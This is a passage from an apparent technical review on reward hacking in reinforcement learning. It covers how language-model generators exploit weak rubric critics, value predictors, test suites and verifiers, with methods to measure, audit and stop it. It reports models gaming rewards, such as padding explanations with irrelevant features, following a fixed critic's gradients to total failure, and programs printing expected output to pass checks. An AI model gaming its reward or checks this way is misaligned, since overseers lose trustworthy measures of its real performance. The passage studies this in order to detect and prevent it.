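Under the weak critic, the training reward rose sharply in both domains, while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The generator had therefore made some real improvement, mostly in the first half of training. Under the strong critic, the two rewards stayed close throughout.

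HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar pattern. The weak-critic run's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strong-critic run reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Measuring the weak-critic run only at the start and end would have shown a clear improvement and missed the decline.

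The pattern did not depend on the generator's size. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-critic medical run with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter generators, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed about 25 percentage points. The larger generators earned more credit from the panel but exploited the critic no less. Each configuration had only one training run, so the study did not measure how much results vary between runs.

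The exploitation rate can rise even if the critic's recall on each kind of error stays the same. Its denominator contains only new credit, which includes credit for genuine improvements. Fewer of these remain once the generator has learned the criteria it can satisfy properly, so the wrong share of new credit can grow. Random variation between samples also affects the rate, because a criterion near the borderline may lose credit at one checkpoint and regain it at the next. Sampling the same checkpoint twice, and treating the second sample as if it came later, would show how large the rate is without any training in between.

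The percentages in such studies also have different denominators, so the same critic can have several error rates on the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues report that false positives made up 10.3% of all the weak medical critic's judgments before training. The starting model's reference reward of 0.25 suggests that the panel rejected about three quarters of the criteria. On that rough assumption, the critic passed about 14% of the criteria it should have rejected, and errors made up about 36% of the credit it gave.

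### A check that needs no panel

Grading every criterion with three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the generator's own probabilities to compare how it answers a prompt with and without the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the generator writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The same generator then computes the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric and once without it:

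gap = average of (log-probability without rubric − log-probability with rubric)

The gap is negative on average because the generator wrote the answers with the rubric present. As the gap moves towards zero, the answers the generator writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence between the generator's answer distributions with and without the rubric, adjusted for length.

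Across the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak critics, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then stalled or reversed. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. In the comparison of three generator sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

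The gap could also have closed because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by having the panel grade those answers in both weak-critic runs. In the medical run, the answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, about twice the generator's highest score without the rubric. Growing length doesn't explain the closing gap either, since answers lengthened most in the runs where the gap stalled.

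This check works best as a signal for when to stop. It doesn't identify which errors the critic misses, and it requires a written rubric that the generator can already follow when shown it. A generator that answers no better with the rubric than without it would have a small gap from the start. The gap also measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

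### More of the same errors

Mahmoud and colleagues found little sign that the kinds of errors the critic missed changed over training. We might expect a change if training replaces the errors a critic catches with ones it misses. They collected 53,447 cases in which the critic gave new credit and the panel unanimously rejected it. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why each verdict had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories.

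In 36.0% of wrong credits, the critic accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, such as one of two required facts. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied, or a claim that lacked the required explanation. In the remaining 29.4%, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting an answer on the right topic that never made the required claim. These proportions barely varied during training, between domains, or between the two critics, although the weak critic gave about seven times as many wrong credits.

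In the selection model, the mix of errors shifts towards the categories the critic catches least. A stable mix therefore requires the critic to have about the same average catch rate in every category throughout training. Its recall can still fall if catch rates vary inside the categories, because the variance that drives the fall has two parts:

Var(*c*) = average variance within categories + variance between category averages

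Filtering changes each category's share of the errors only when average catch rates differ between categories. Suppose half the errors in every category are blatant, with a catch rate of 0.9, and half are subtle, with a catch rate of 0.1. One filtering pass cuts the critic's recall from 50% to 18% and raises subtle errors from 50% to 90% of those remaining, but each category's share of the errors stays the same.

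The categories in the study are broad enough for this to happen. An answer that omits one of two required facts and an answer worded to make the missing fact seem present both count as partial satisfaction. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to leave out the topic and describe only the logical structure of the failure, which removes much of the detail that would distinguish finer types. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* illustrates how much variety one category can hold. On the programming task with the most persistent wrong rewards, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

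But selection within categories is only a possibility. Answers in the weak-critic medical run became about four times as long, and a longer answer touches on more criteria without necessarily meeting them. That alone could have increased every kind of wrong credit. Wrong credit had plenty of room to grow because the starting model met only a minority of the criteria. Training also favours an answer that wrongly gets credit for a criterion over one that plainly omits it.

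Tracking the critic's recall within each category would help distinguish these explanations, but it requires sorting the errors the critic catches as well as those it misses. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted only the misses. Falling recall within categories would suggest that the errors are harder to catch, while steady recall with a growing number of attempts would suggest that the number of attempts is the cause.

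### Separating selection from general improvement

The critic's recall can fall because training selected for errors it misses or because the generator became more skilled. A *control generator* separates these two causes. It is as accurate as the trained generator, according to the reference judge, but has never trained against this critic.

The cleanest control is the same starting model trained on the same prompts with rewards from another source, such as an unrelated critic or, where one exists, an exact checker. The team then picks the control checkpoint whose accuracy matches the trained generator's and runs the original critic on both sets of errors. If the critic catches 74% of the starting model's errors, 60% of the control's and 35% of the trained generator's, general improvement accounts for about 14 points of the decline and selection for about 25. The comparison will understate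 selection if the control's critic misses some of the same kinds of errors as the original critic.

A further check is to measure recall with a second critic that was equally accurate at the start and was not used to train either generator. If training selected for errors that the training critic is particularly prone to miss, the second critic's recall should drop less from the control's errors to the trained generator's. If recall drops 25 points for both critics, either the trained generator's errors are harder to catch in general or the critics have the same weaknesses.

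The experiment behind a widely repeated figure shows why the control matters. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that the true negative rate (recall on errors) of a "reference-free" verifier, one with no answer key, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger. The figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5-72B to judge Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. Neither generator had trained against the verifier, so none of the 51-point fall came from selection by the verifier.

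Those two generators also differ in model family. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the verifier, which may make its mistakes look more familiar to the verifier. Zhou and colleagues saw the same general trend for nearly all of their 15 verifiers and in all three domains, so family resemblance is unlikely to explain the whole trend. They also compared recall only on problems where every generator gave at least one wrong answer. A control-generator study needs the same restriction, because otherwise the stronger model's errors would come from a different set of problems.

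The share of correct answers that the verifiers accepted also rose toward 100% as generators got stronger. A verifier that accepts nearly everything a fluent model writes would show both trends. Teams should therefore report both the critic's recall and how often it accepts correct outputs.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* comes closest to the control design, but it uses test suites instead of a critic model. Its two groups of runs used the same starting model, 250 programming tasks, random seeds and amount of training. One group was rewarded for passing about three original tests per task, and the other for passing about a hundred additional ones. After 400 steps, their scores on held-out tasks differed by 0.2 percentage points in the main model family, so the generators were already well matched.

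The study also sampled the untrained models to see whether they already wrote wrong programs that passed the original tests. On 9 of the 11 tasks with persistent wrong rewards, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's accepted errors as among the trained model's. Without this comparison, it would have been easy to conclude that the model had learned these errors from the tests.

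Gupta and Joshi conclude, partly from Zhou and colleagues' result, that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a generator produces false positives it can exploit. They add that this "has not been measured directly in RL". That remark is too strong for rubric critics, because a later part of the same survey reports the rise from 39% to 65% that Mahmoud and colleagues measured during reinforcement learning. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also tracked natural false positives during training and found no growth, even in runs of 800 steps.

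Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of new credit was wrong, and the test-suite study measured what share of all rewarded programs were wrong. Neither figure is the share of each checkpoint's errors that the critic caught. The rubric study also didn't compare its generator with an equally strong one trained on another signal, so it shows that exploitation of a weak critic grew, but not how much of that growth came from selection.

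### How the measurement can mislead

A reference judge can miss some of the same errors as the critic, and those errors are then left out of the count. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made so many of the same errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones. They also describe an experiment in which generators trained against reasoning judges then fooled the stronger "gold" judge used to evaluate them.

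A stronger reference may help least when the generator is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier narrowed as generators improved. In an exploratory test, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. Each score was the probability of ranking a correct program above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.89 and 0.79 on errors from a small generator, but between 0.59 and 0.64 on errors from the two large models themselves, where swapping the judges made little difference.

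Grading instructions can cause even good judges to miss errors. After the strong-critic medical run, the panel members preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and far less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. A reference that uses the critic's rubric cannot detect this problem, so some reference checks should not use the rubric.

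Requiring all three judges to agree tends to undercount the credit a critic wrongly gives. If each judge independently rejects 90% of that credit, all three reject only 73% of it. The undercount can also grow during training if errors become subtler and split the panel more often, which would hide part of any rise in wrong credit. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, but that is strictly true only if the panel never unanimously rejects a criterion that the answer meets. When the panel's unanimous verdicts were compared with labels from medical and science experts, they scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. The strong training critic scored about the same, so some of the 15% to 28% of its new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved.

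The reference's mistaken rejections distort measured recall more as real errors become rarer. Suppose the reference catches every real error but also rejects 1% of correct outputs. In the worked example, this lowers measured recall from 74% to 70% at the start, but from 16% to 9% after four passes, so part of the measured decline is an artefact. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a severe case. Its audit confirmed only 48% of the apparent false positives in the main model family as wrong code. The others included correct programs that the additional tests rejected by mistake.

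Even with a perfect reference, a sample may contain too few errors to estimate the critic's recall. In the worked example, 1,000 outputs from the starting generator contain about 150 errors, enough to estimate recall to within about 7 percentage points. After four passes, 1,000 outputs contain about 12 errors. The critic catches about two of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of 2% to 48%. Estimating recall as precisely as before would take about 8,500 outputs. If a sample contains no errors, recall is undefined. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reward checkers, reports such rates as "N/A" instead of zero.

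Flat trends also call for caution, because the sample may be too small to reveal a rise. In the 800-step runs of the test-suite study, one model family had enough data for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. In the other, a rise of about four points over the whole run would have gone undetected roughly 63% of the time. Developers can enlarge the sample by planting errors in good outputs, but the critic's recall on planted errors may differ from its recall on errors that survived training.

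## Estimating how soon the critic stops being useful

The number of training steps before a critic stops being useful varies between runs, so developers have to estimate it for each run from the kind of critic, the way the generator uses it, and a few early measurements. In the experiments below, training against one fixed critic reduced the generator's true success rate to zero. With another, the generator had almost nothing left to learn after a few steps. A third critic, whose rules were missing one, did no visible harm in 150 steps.

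A critic can stop being useful in two ways. When the remaining errors are ones it seldom catches, like type C in the earlier examples, it provides little further signal, and more training against it mostly wastes computing time. It can also overrate errors, like type D, which makes its scores misleading, so that further training undoes earlier gains.

### Steps, samples and KL divergence

The number of training steps before a critic stops being useful doesn't carry over from one run to another, though steps are the easiest measure to track. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a generator trained for 150 steps against a noisy verifier ended with a true score of 0.678. With an earlier training setup, which had twice the learning rate, half as many answers per prompt and no cap on update size, the true score after 150 steps was 0.083.

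For best-of-*n* selection, the natural clock is *n*, the number of samples the critic chooses from. It converts directly into KL divergence, provided no two samples tie:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Choosing from 16 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.8, compared with 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. Doubling the number of samples never adds more than 0.7. By contrast, when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled it.

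KL divergence gives clean trends within one method, but the same paper advises against using it to compare methods. Training can change features of the output that the critic ignores, which raises the divergence without affecting the critic's score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal.

The worked example with error types A to C shows that a critic can lose most of its recall while the generator changes little. Four filtering passes cut the critic's recall from 74% to 16%, but the generator's KL divergence from the starting model reaches only 0.14. Discarding every wrong output would raise the divergence only to ln(1/0.85), or 0.16. A team that tracked only KL divergence would conclude that the generator had barely changed. The divergence had to reach about 6 before type D errors took over.

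### A critic whose gradients the generator follows

Han and colleagues report the sharpest collapse. Their critic is the value predictor described earlier, and one of their tasks is Game24, in which the generator must combine four numbers, using each once, to reach 24. As a test, they left the critic fixed instead of refitting it.

Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's value on the training batches rose from about 3 logits to over 80. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so 3 corresponds to a predicted success rate of 95%, and 80 to a predicted chance of failure below one in 10³⁴. Over the same period, the true success rate on those batches fell from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on held-out puzzles started at 44.0%, peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%.

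The fixed critic had looked excellent before training. Its predictions correlated at 0.93 with the true outcomes. When it ranked several attempts at the same puzzle, its first choice was right 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random choice. Han and colleagues report that training the fixed critic on more outputs, or giving it an architecture that makes a prediction for every token, did not prevent the collapse. The generator exploited the critic within a few hundred updates.

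Joint training prevented the decline. When Han and colleagues refitted the critic's small output layer after every generator update, held-out accuracy peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. The fixed critic had therefore produced a little over a third of the available gain before accuracy fell. But refitting was not enough to fix poor critics. Three variants with correlations between 0.43 and 0.65 also received regular refits, and their generators still ended between 4% and 13%.

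How soon the critic stops being useful depends on how the generator uses it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator has to sample an error that the critic overrates before training can reinforce it. Han and colleagues instead differentiate the critic to find how to change each coordinate of a half-refined answer to raise the predicted value. This gradient can lead the generator to overrated answers it has never sampled.

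It also carries far more information per sample. Han and colleagues split 256 attempts into random halves, and the average gradients from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.79 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The usual score-based estimate for the same generator was indistinguishable from noise even with 2,048 attempts. A generator that can learn from a critic this efficiently can also exploit it just as efficiently. With the critic fixed, only the size of the updates limited how far the generator moved.

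Han and colleagues also tested how far such a gradient can be trusted by moving the starting generator one straight step along the fixed critic's average gradient. A step a quarter or half as long as the distance covered by a full training run raised Game24 accuracy by about 4 points. A step of the full distance lowered it by 1.2 points, although the confidence interval included zero. On Countdown, a similar arithmetic task, the full step still raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so the safe distance differed between the two tasks.

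These results come from one generator with 105 million parameters, and the critic is a value predictor, so part of its error comes from being out of date. But that alone is unlikely to explain why it predicted near-certain success while every answer failed. The experiment is best read as an upper limit on how quickly a critic stops being useful, because a generator that receives only scores from a judge can reach the same kind of failure only much more slowly.

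### Training against an exact oracle

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* covers the more common setup, in which the generator sees only scores. The task was chosen so that a program could compute the true score exactly. The generator, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, receives a set of rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's tool calls and one decision made under those rules. It must explain the decision in two to four sentences, citing the features that determined it, such as the user's role or the destination of the data.

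There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the oracle can check all of them. For each decision, it lists every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if any feature is removed from the set. An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Its coverage is the largest share of any single reason's features that it cites. The true score, or faithfulness, is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

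The researchers trained the generator for 150 steps against each of several degraded verifiers. The oracle also scored every output in these runs, but its scores did not affect training. The generator started with a true score of 0.731 on rule sets it had not trained on. Two runs that used the oracle's scores as the reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

One degraded verifier, the sufficiency proxy, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature passes easily. After 150 steps, the proxy score was 0.940, while true faithfulness had fallen to 0.667. A second run ended at 0.639. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered. It scored 1.00 on the proxy and 0.55 on the oracle.

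The number of cited features diverged from that in the other runs within the first third of training, or about 50 steps. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the change.

Another verifier used a copy of the rules with one rule missing. Its scores were far too low, but the generators trained against it ended at 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of the two oracle runs. Lowering every score in a group by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, and the missing rule mostly shifted scores without changing which explanation ranked higher.

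A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision stopped being useful almost immediately. Nearly every explanation passed, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward. This left the generator with nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

### Auditing a critic before training

The researchers also tested whether they could predict these outcomes from the verifier alone. They wrote artificial explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and gave them to each verifier. They then calculated two numbers:

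- The *selection error* is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5.
- The *signed gap* is the verifier's average score minus the average true score. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after 150 steps |
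|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Coverage only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Right decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| 15% random noise in cited features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Some features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

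Verifiers with a selection error below 0.1 did little or no harm. Above that, the sign of the gap is a better guide to the kind of failure than to how severe it is. The sufficiency proxy and the noisy verifier had similar selection errors and reduced the generator's faithfulness by about the same amount, but the generator learned to pad only when trained against the sufficiency proxy.

The sign matters more once we allow for steps that taught nothing. The researchers fitted the loss in true score, relative to the oracle runs, as

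loss ≈ *k* × selection error × share of steps with unequal rewards

where *k* was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Per step that carried a signal, optimistic errors therefore did more than twice the damage. The formula was fitted after these runs had finished, so its close match to them is not a prediction.

The researchers repeated the work in a second software framework with two model families, and the effects were in the same direction. The sufficiency proxy lowered the true score in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per informative step.

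The size of the damage did not replicate. The ten runs lost between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an original average of 0.218. For the first run, the original formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the measured loss was 0.084. Changing the number of trained parameters or their numerical precision did not explain the difference.

Extending the runs of a weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 150 to 300 steps produced no measurable damage, but giving it more supervised practice before the 150 steps raised the loss from 0.017 to 0.087. Apparently, the generator had to be competent enough to exploit the verifier for damage to occur, so the same number of steps could be safe for one generator and harmful for another. The audit can flag a dangerous verifier, but it can't predict how many steps remain before the verifier stops being useful.

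An audit also depends on what its designers thought to include. This one revealed the weakness of the sufficiency proxy because the test set contained padded explanations. *Verifier fuzzing* widens the search by generating wrong answers automatically. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray applies known kinds of mutation to simple tasks. In one kind, the program prints the expected output instead of returning it. He then compares a deliberately buggy verifier with a stricter one.

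The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none of the same cases. In mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers then made no difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

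Ray also ran math-verify, an open-source checker, on 60 wrong answers. It accepted ten, all of which gave the right number in prose but not in the required final-answer format. Whether those count as errors depends on the task's rules.

Fuzzing suggests a fourth way to measure how long a critic stays useful, which is to count the verdicts needed to find an exploit. Ray's program searched a fixed pool of answer templates and fooled the buggy mathematics verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all of them. Random draws would do about as well if three quarters of the templates worked. The speed therefore reflects which templates were in the pool, and a language model that rarely writes answers like the ones that worked would take much longer.

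### Where true quality peaks

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) gives an early example of too much selection reducing accuracy. A verifier chose the best of many candidate solutions to grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then fell. By the formula above, choosing from 400 candidates corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.0.

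*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* then described the whole curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized generators against them. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

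best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Under these formulas, the gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-*n* and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

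Under reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant across reward models of different sizes. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and later. More training data generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed little better than chance. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

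In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only stopped the generator earlier on the same curve, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work supports the rise and fall of the gold score more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, the shape used for best-of-*n*, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

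*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of data behind the critic. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the possible gain satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the limit on KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the critic, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. Among the compared answers that are relevant, the best is expected to beat the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

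The useful amount of KL divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of *M*, the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, this relation explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The bound shows where gains must level off, but it doesn't predict how steeply quality falls afterwards.

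### What sets the speed

Access to the critic's gradients makes the largest difference to how soon the critic stops being useful, because the generator no longer has to discover by chance an error that the critic overrates. Such access may also cancel the benefit of a stronger critic. A larger reward model delayed the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and exploitation showed no upward trend with Mahmoud and colleagues' strong rubric critic, but both critics supplied only scores. When Han and colleagues improved a fixed critic whose gradients the generator followed, the collapse still occurred.

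When the generator receives only scores, the critic stops being useful sooner if it overrates something the generator can easily produce. Padding an explanation is easy, so the sufficiency proxy failed within 150 steps. The verifier with the missing rule also gave wrong scores, but no simple habit would raise them. A flaw that takes more skill to exploit may stay harmless until the generator improves, so it is worth repeating an audit's tests on the generator's own outputs during training.

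A KL limit caps how far an overrated error can spread, but it also stops some real improvement. It does little to prevent exhaustion, since the critic in the worked example loses most of its recall at a divergence of 0.14. A team that relies on a KL limit still needs to measure recall.

### How long to train before the next check

Suppose a team trains a generator with reinforcement learning against a fixed judge that gives graded scores. The audit shows that the judge is optimistic, so the team makes its first checks early, at steps 50 and 100. On 1,000 held-out prompts, the reference judge's average score is 0.20 above its starting value at step 50 and 0.30 above it at step 100. The KL divergence is 0.5 at step 50 and 2 at step 100.

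The divergence has quadrupled while the steps doubled, so *d* is growing in proportion to the number of steps. The team can therefore measure *d* in units of 50 steps, which changes only the constants in the reinforcement learning formula. The first check gives α = 0.20. The second gives

0.30 = 2(0.20 − β ln 2), so β = 0.072

The predicted peak is at e^(0.20/0.072 − 1), or about 5.9 units. That is roughly step 290, with a gain of 0.42.

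The estimated peak at step 290 is sensitive to sampling error, so the team shouldn't simply train to that step. If the second gain had been 0.29, the peak would be at about step 230, and if it had been 0.31, at step 400. A difference of 0.01 is about one standard error for 1,000 prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

It can instead choose a schedule that works wherever the peak turns out to be. If *x* is the number of steps divided by the number at the peak, the formula reduces to

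share of the highest gain = *x*(1 − ln *x*)

The generator has 85% of the highest gain at half the peak's step count, 89% at one and a half times that count, and 61% at twice that count. Suppose the team saves the generator at every check, and each check comes at 1.5 times the step count of the previous one. If the peak lies within the range of the checks, the best saved version has at least 98% of the highest gain. Doubling the step count each time would guarantee 94%.

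The next check should therefore come at step 150. The formula predicts a gain of 0.36 there, 0.41 at step 225 and 0.42 at step 338. If the gain at step 150 is still 0.30 or lower, the team should return to the version from step 100 and examine what the judge has started passing since then. If the predictions hold, the team should stop training at step 225, even though the judge's score would probably keep rising, because the next 113 steps would add less than the measurement can detect.

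Real runs can decline more slowly than the formula predicts. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a fifth of its gain by step 450, while the formula predicts a loss of more than half by then. Runs can also decline much faster than predicted if the generator follows the critic's gradients. In that case, testing the critic at widening intervals is unsafe, and Han and colleagues test theirs every 10 iterations.

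## Collecting new training data for the critic

When a critic's measured recall falls, the most direct fix is to train it on the errors it now misses. Those errors are hard to collect because they are mixed in with a much larger number of correct outputs that the critic also passed.

### Labels from the critic's own verdicts

In the worked example with error types A to C, suppose a team draws 10,000 new outputs after four filtering passes, when type A errors have almost disappeared, and labels each output with the critic's verdict.

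| Output | Number | Labelled "wrong" | Labelled "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type B error | 29 | 15 | 14 |
| Type C error | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| Correct | 9,876 | 0 | 9,876 |

The flagged outputs contain only 20 errors, 15 of them type B, which the critic already catches half the time. Using the passed outputs as examples of correct work adds 104 mislabelled errors. Since 90 of the 95 type C errors are labelled "correct", a new critic that reproduces the proportions in its training data will catch 5% of them, like the old one, and one that gives each type its most common label will catch none. Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because every batch has the same proportions.

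Expert review of the flagged outputs would remove false alarms but leave the 104 mislabelled errors in place. Reviewers would have to search 9,980 passed outputs to find those by hand, and only one in 96 is wrong. In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review an answer. At that pace, finding each missed error would take about 80 hours, even if the reviewers never overlooked one.

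### Planted bugs in CriticGPT

OpenAI avoided this search by paying people to create errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe how contractors edited subtle bugs into Python answers written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as though they had found it in code review. Because the contractors started from ChatGPT's answers, most of the code still resembled what the generator writes.

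OpenAI let the contractors run an existing critic on the edited code and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the critic twice during collection, so the contractors designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

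Even if the rule had been strictly enforced, many easy bugs would have qualified. The critic misses a bug with catch rate *c* at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − *c*³, so a bug it catches 90% of the time would still qualify 27% of the time. If the rule had required the critic to miss all three times, the probability would be (1 − *c*)³, which is 0.1% for the same bug and 86% for a bug as hard as type C.

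Contractors compared four critiques of each edited answer, three from models and one made from the description of the planted bug. They rated each critique on its overall quality and on whether it mentioned the planted bug, left out other serious problems, and invented problems or raised trivial ones. A reward model learned to predict the overall ranking, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT against that reward model, so CriticGPT was rewarded only indirectly for finding the planted bug.

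Planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed more often on which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. In automated evaluations, critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings were the reason.

The results date from the GPT-4 era. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors did on their own. By a rough extrapolation, matching its performance without the special training would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

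However, ChatGPT's raters had already noticed the natural bugs in that test. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find, so the test is weak evidence about errors that reviewers miss. Even on this easier set, CriticGPT sometimes gave less complete critiques than ChatGPT unless the researchers added a search procedure that made its critiques longer. It had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

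Part of that shortfall comes from ChatGPT's larger training budget. CriticGPT did better on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with a budget closer to its own. Planting bugs therefore improved the critic overall but narrowed the range of errors it reported.

One experiment used errors closer to those that survive selection. The researchers sampled many solutions to hard programming-contest problems, used tests to find pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed, and asked contractors to pick the correct one. An early critic's comments did not significantly help them, because it could not spot the bugs in the failed solutions.

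### Planted and natural errors since CriticGPT

Later studies have compared natural and planted errors more directly. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve language models to review hardware designs. For 42 of the designs, the models reviewed two faulty versions, one with a natural bug, written by a model that had failed the task, and one with a planted bug, made by a program that changed a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so a test made only of planted bugs would have understated the miss rate by about a factor of three. A single changed operator may be easier to spot than a generated bug embedded in code that looks right throughout.

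Making planted errors more realistic does not necessarily help a model recognize natural errors as reliably as planted ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice errors planted in step-by-step solutions. They based these errors on the mistakes such models make. In multiplication, 10,000 draws from their error generator reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Yet one model, gemma-3-1B, recognized 83% of planted errors and only 20% of natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, another model recognized 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones.

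The planted errors were realistic in kind, but Wu and colleagues put them at random steps. A model's natural errors occur where the preceding text makes them likely, and a critic built from a similar model may find them plausible for the same reason. Han cites a related finding that 14 open models missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Both results concern models that check themselves, so the gap may be smaller for a separate critic.

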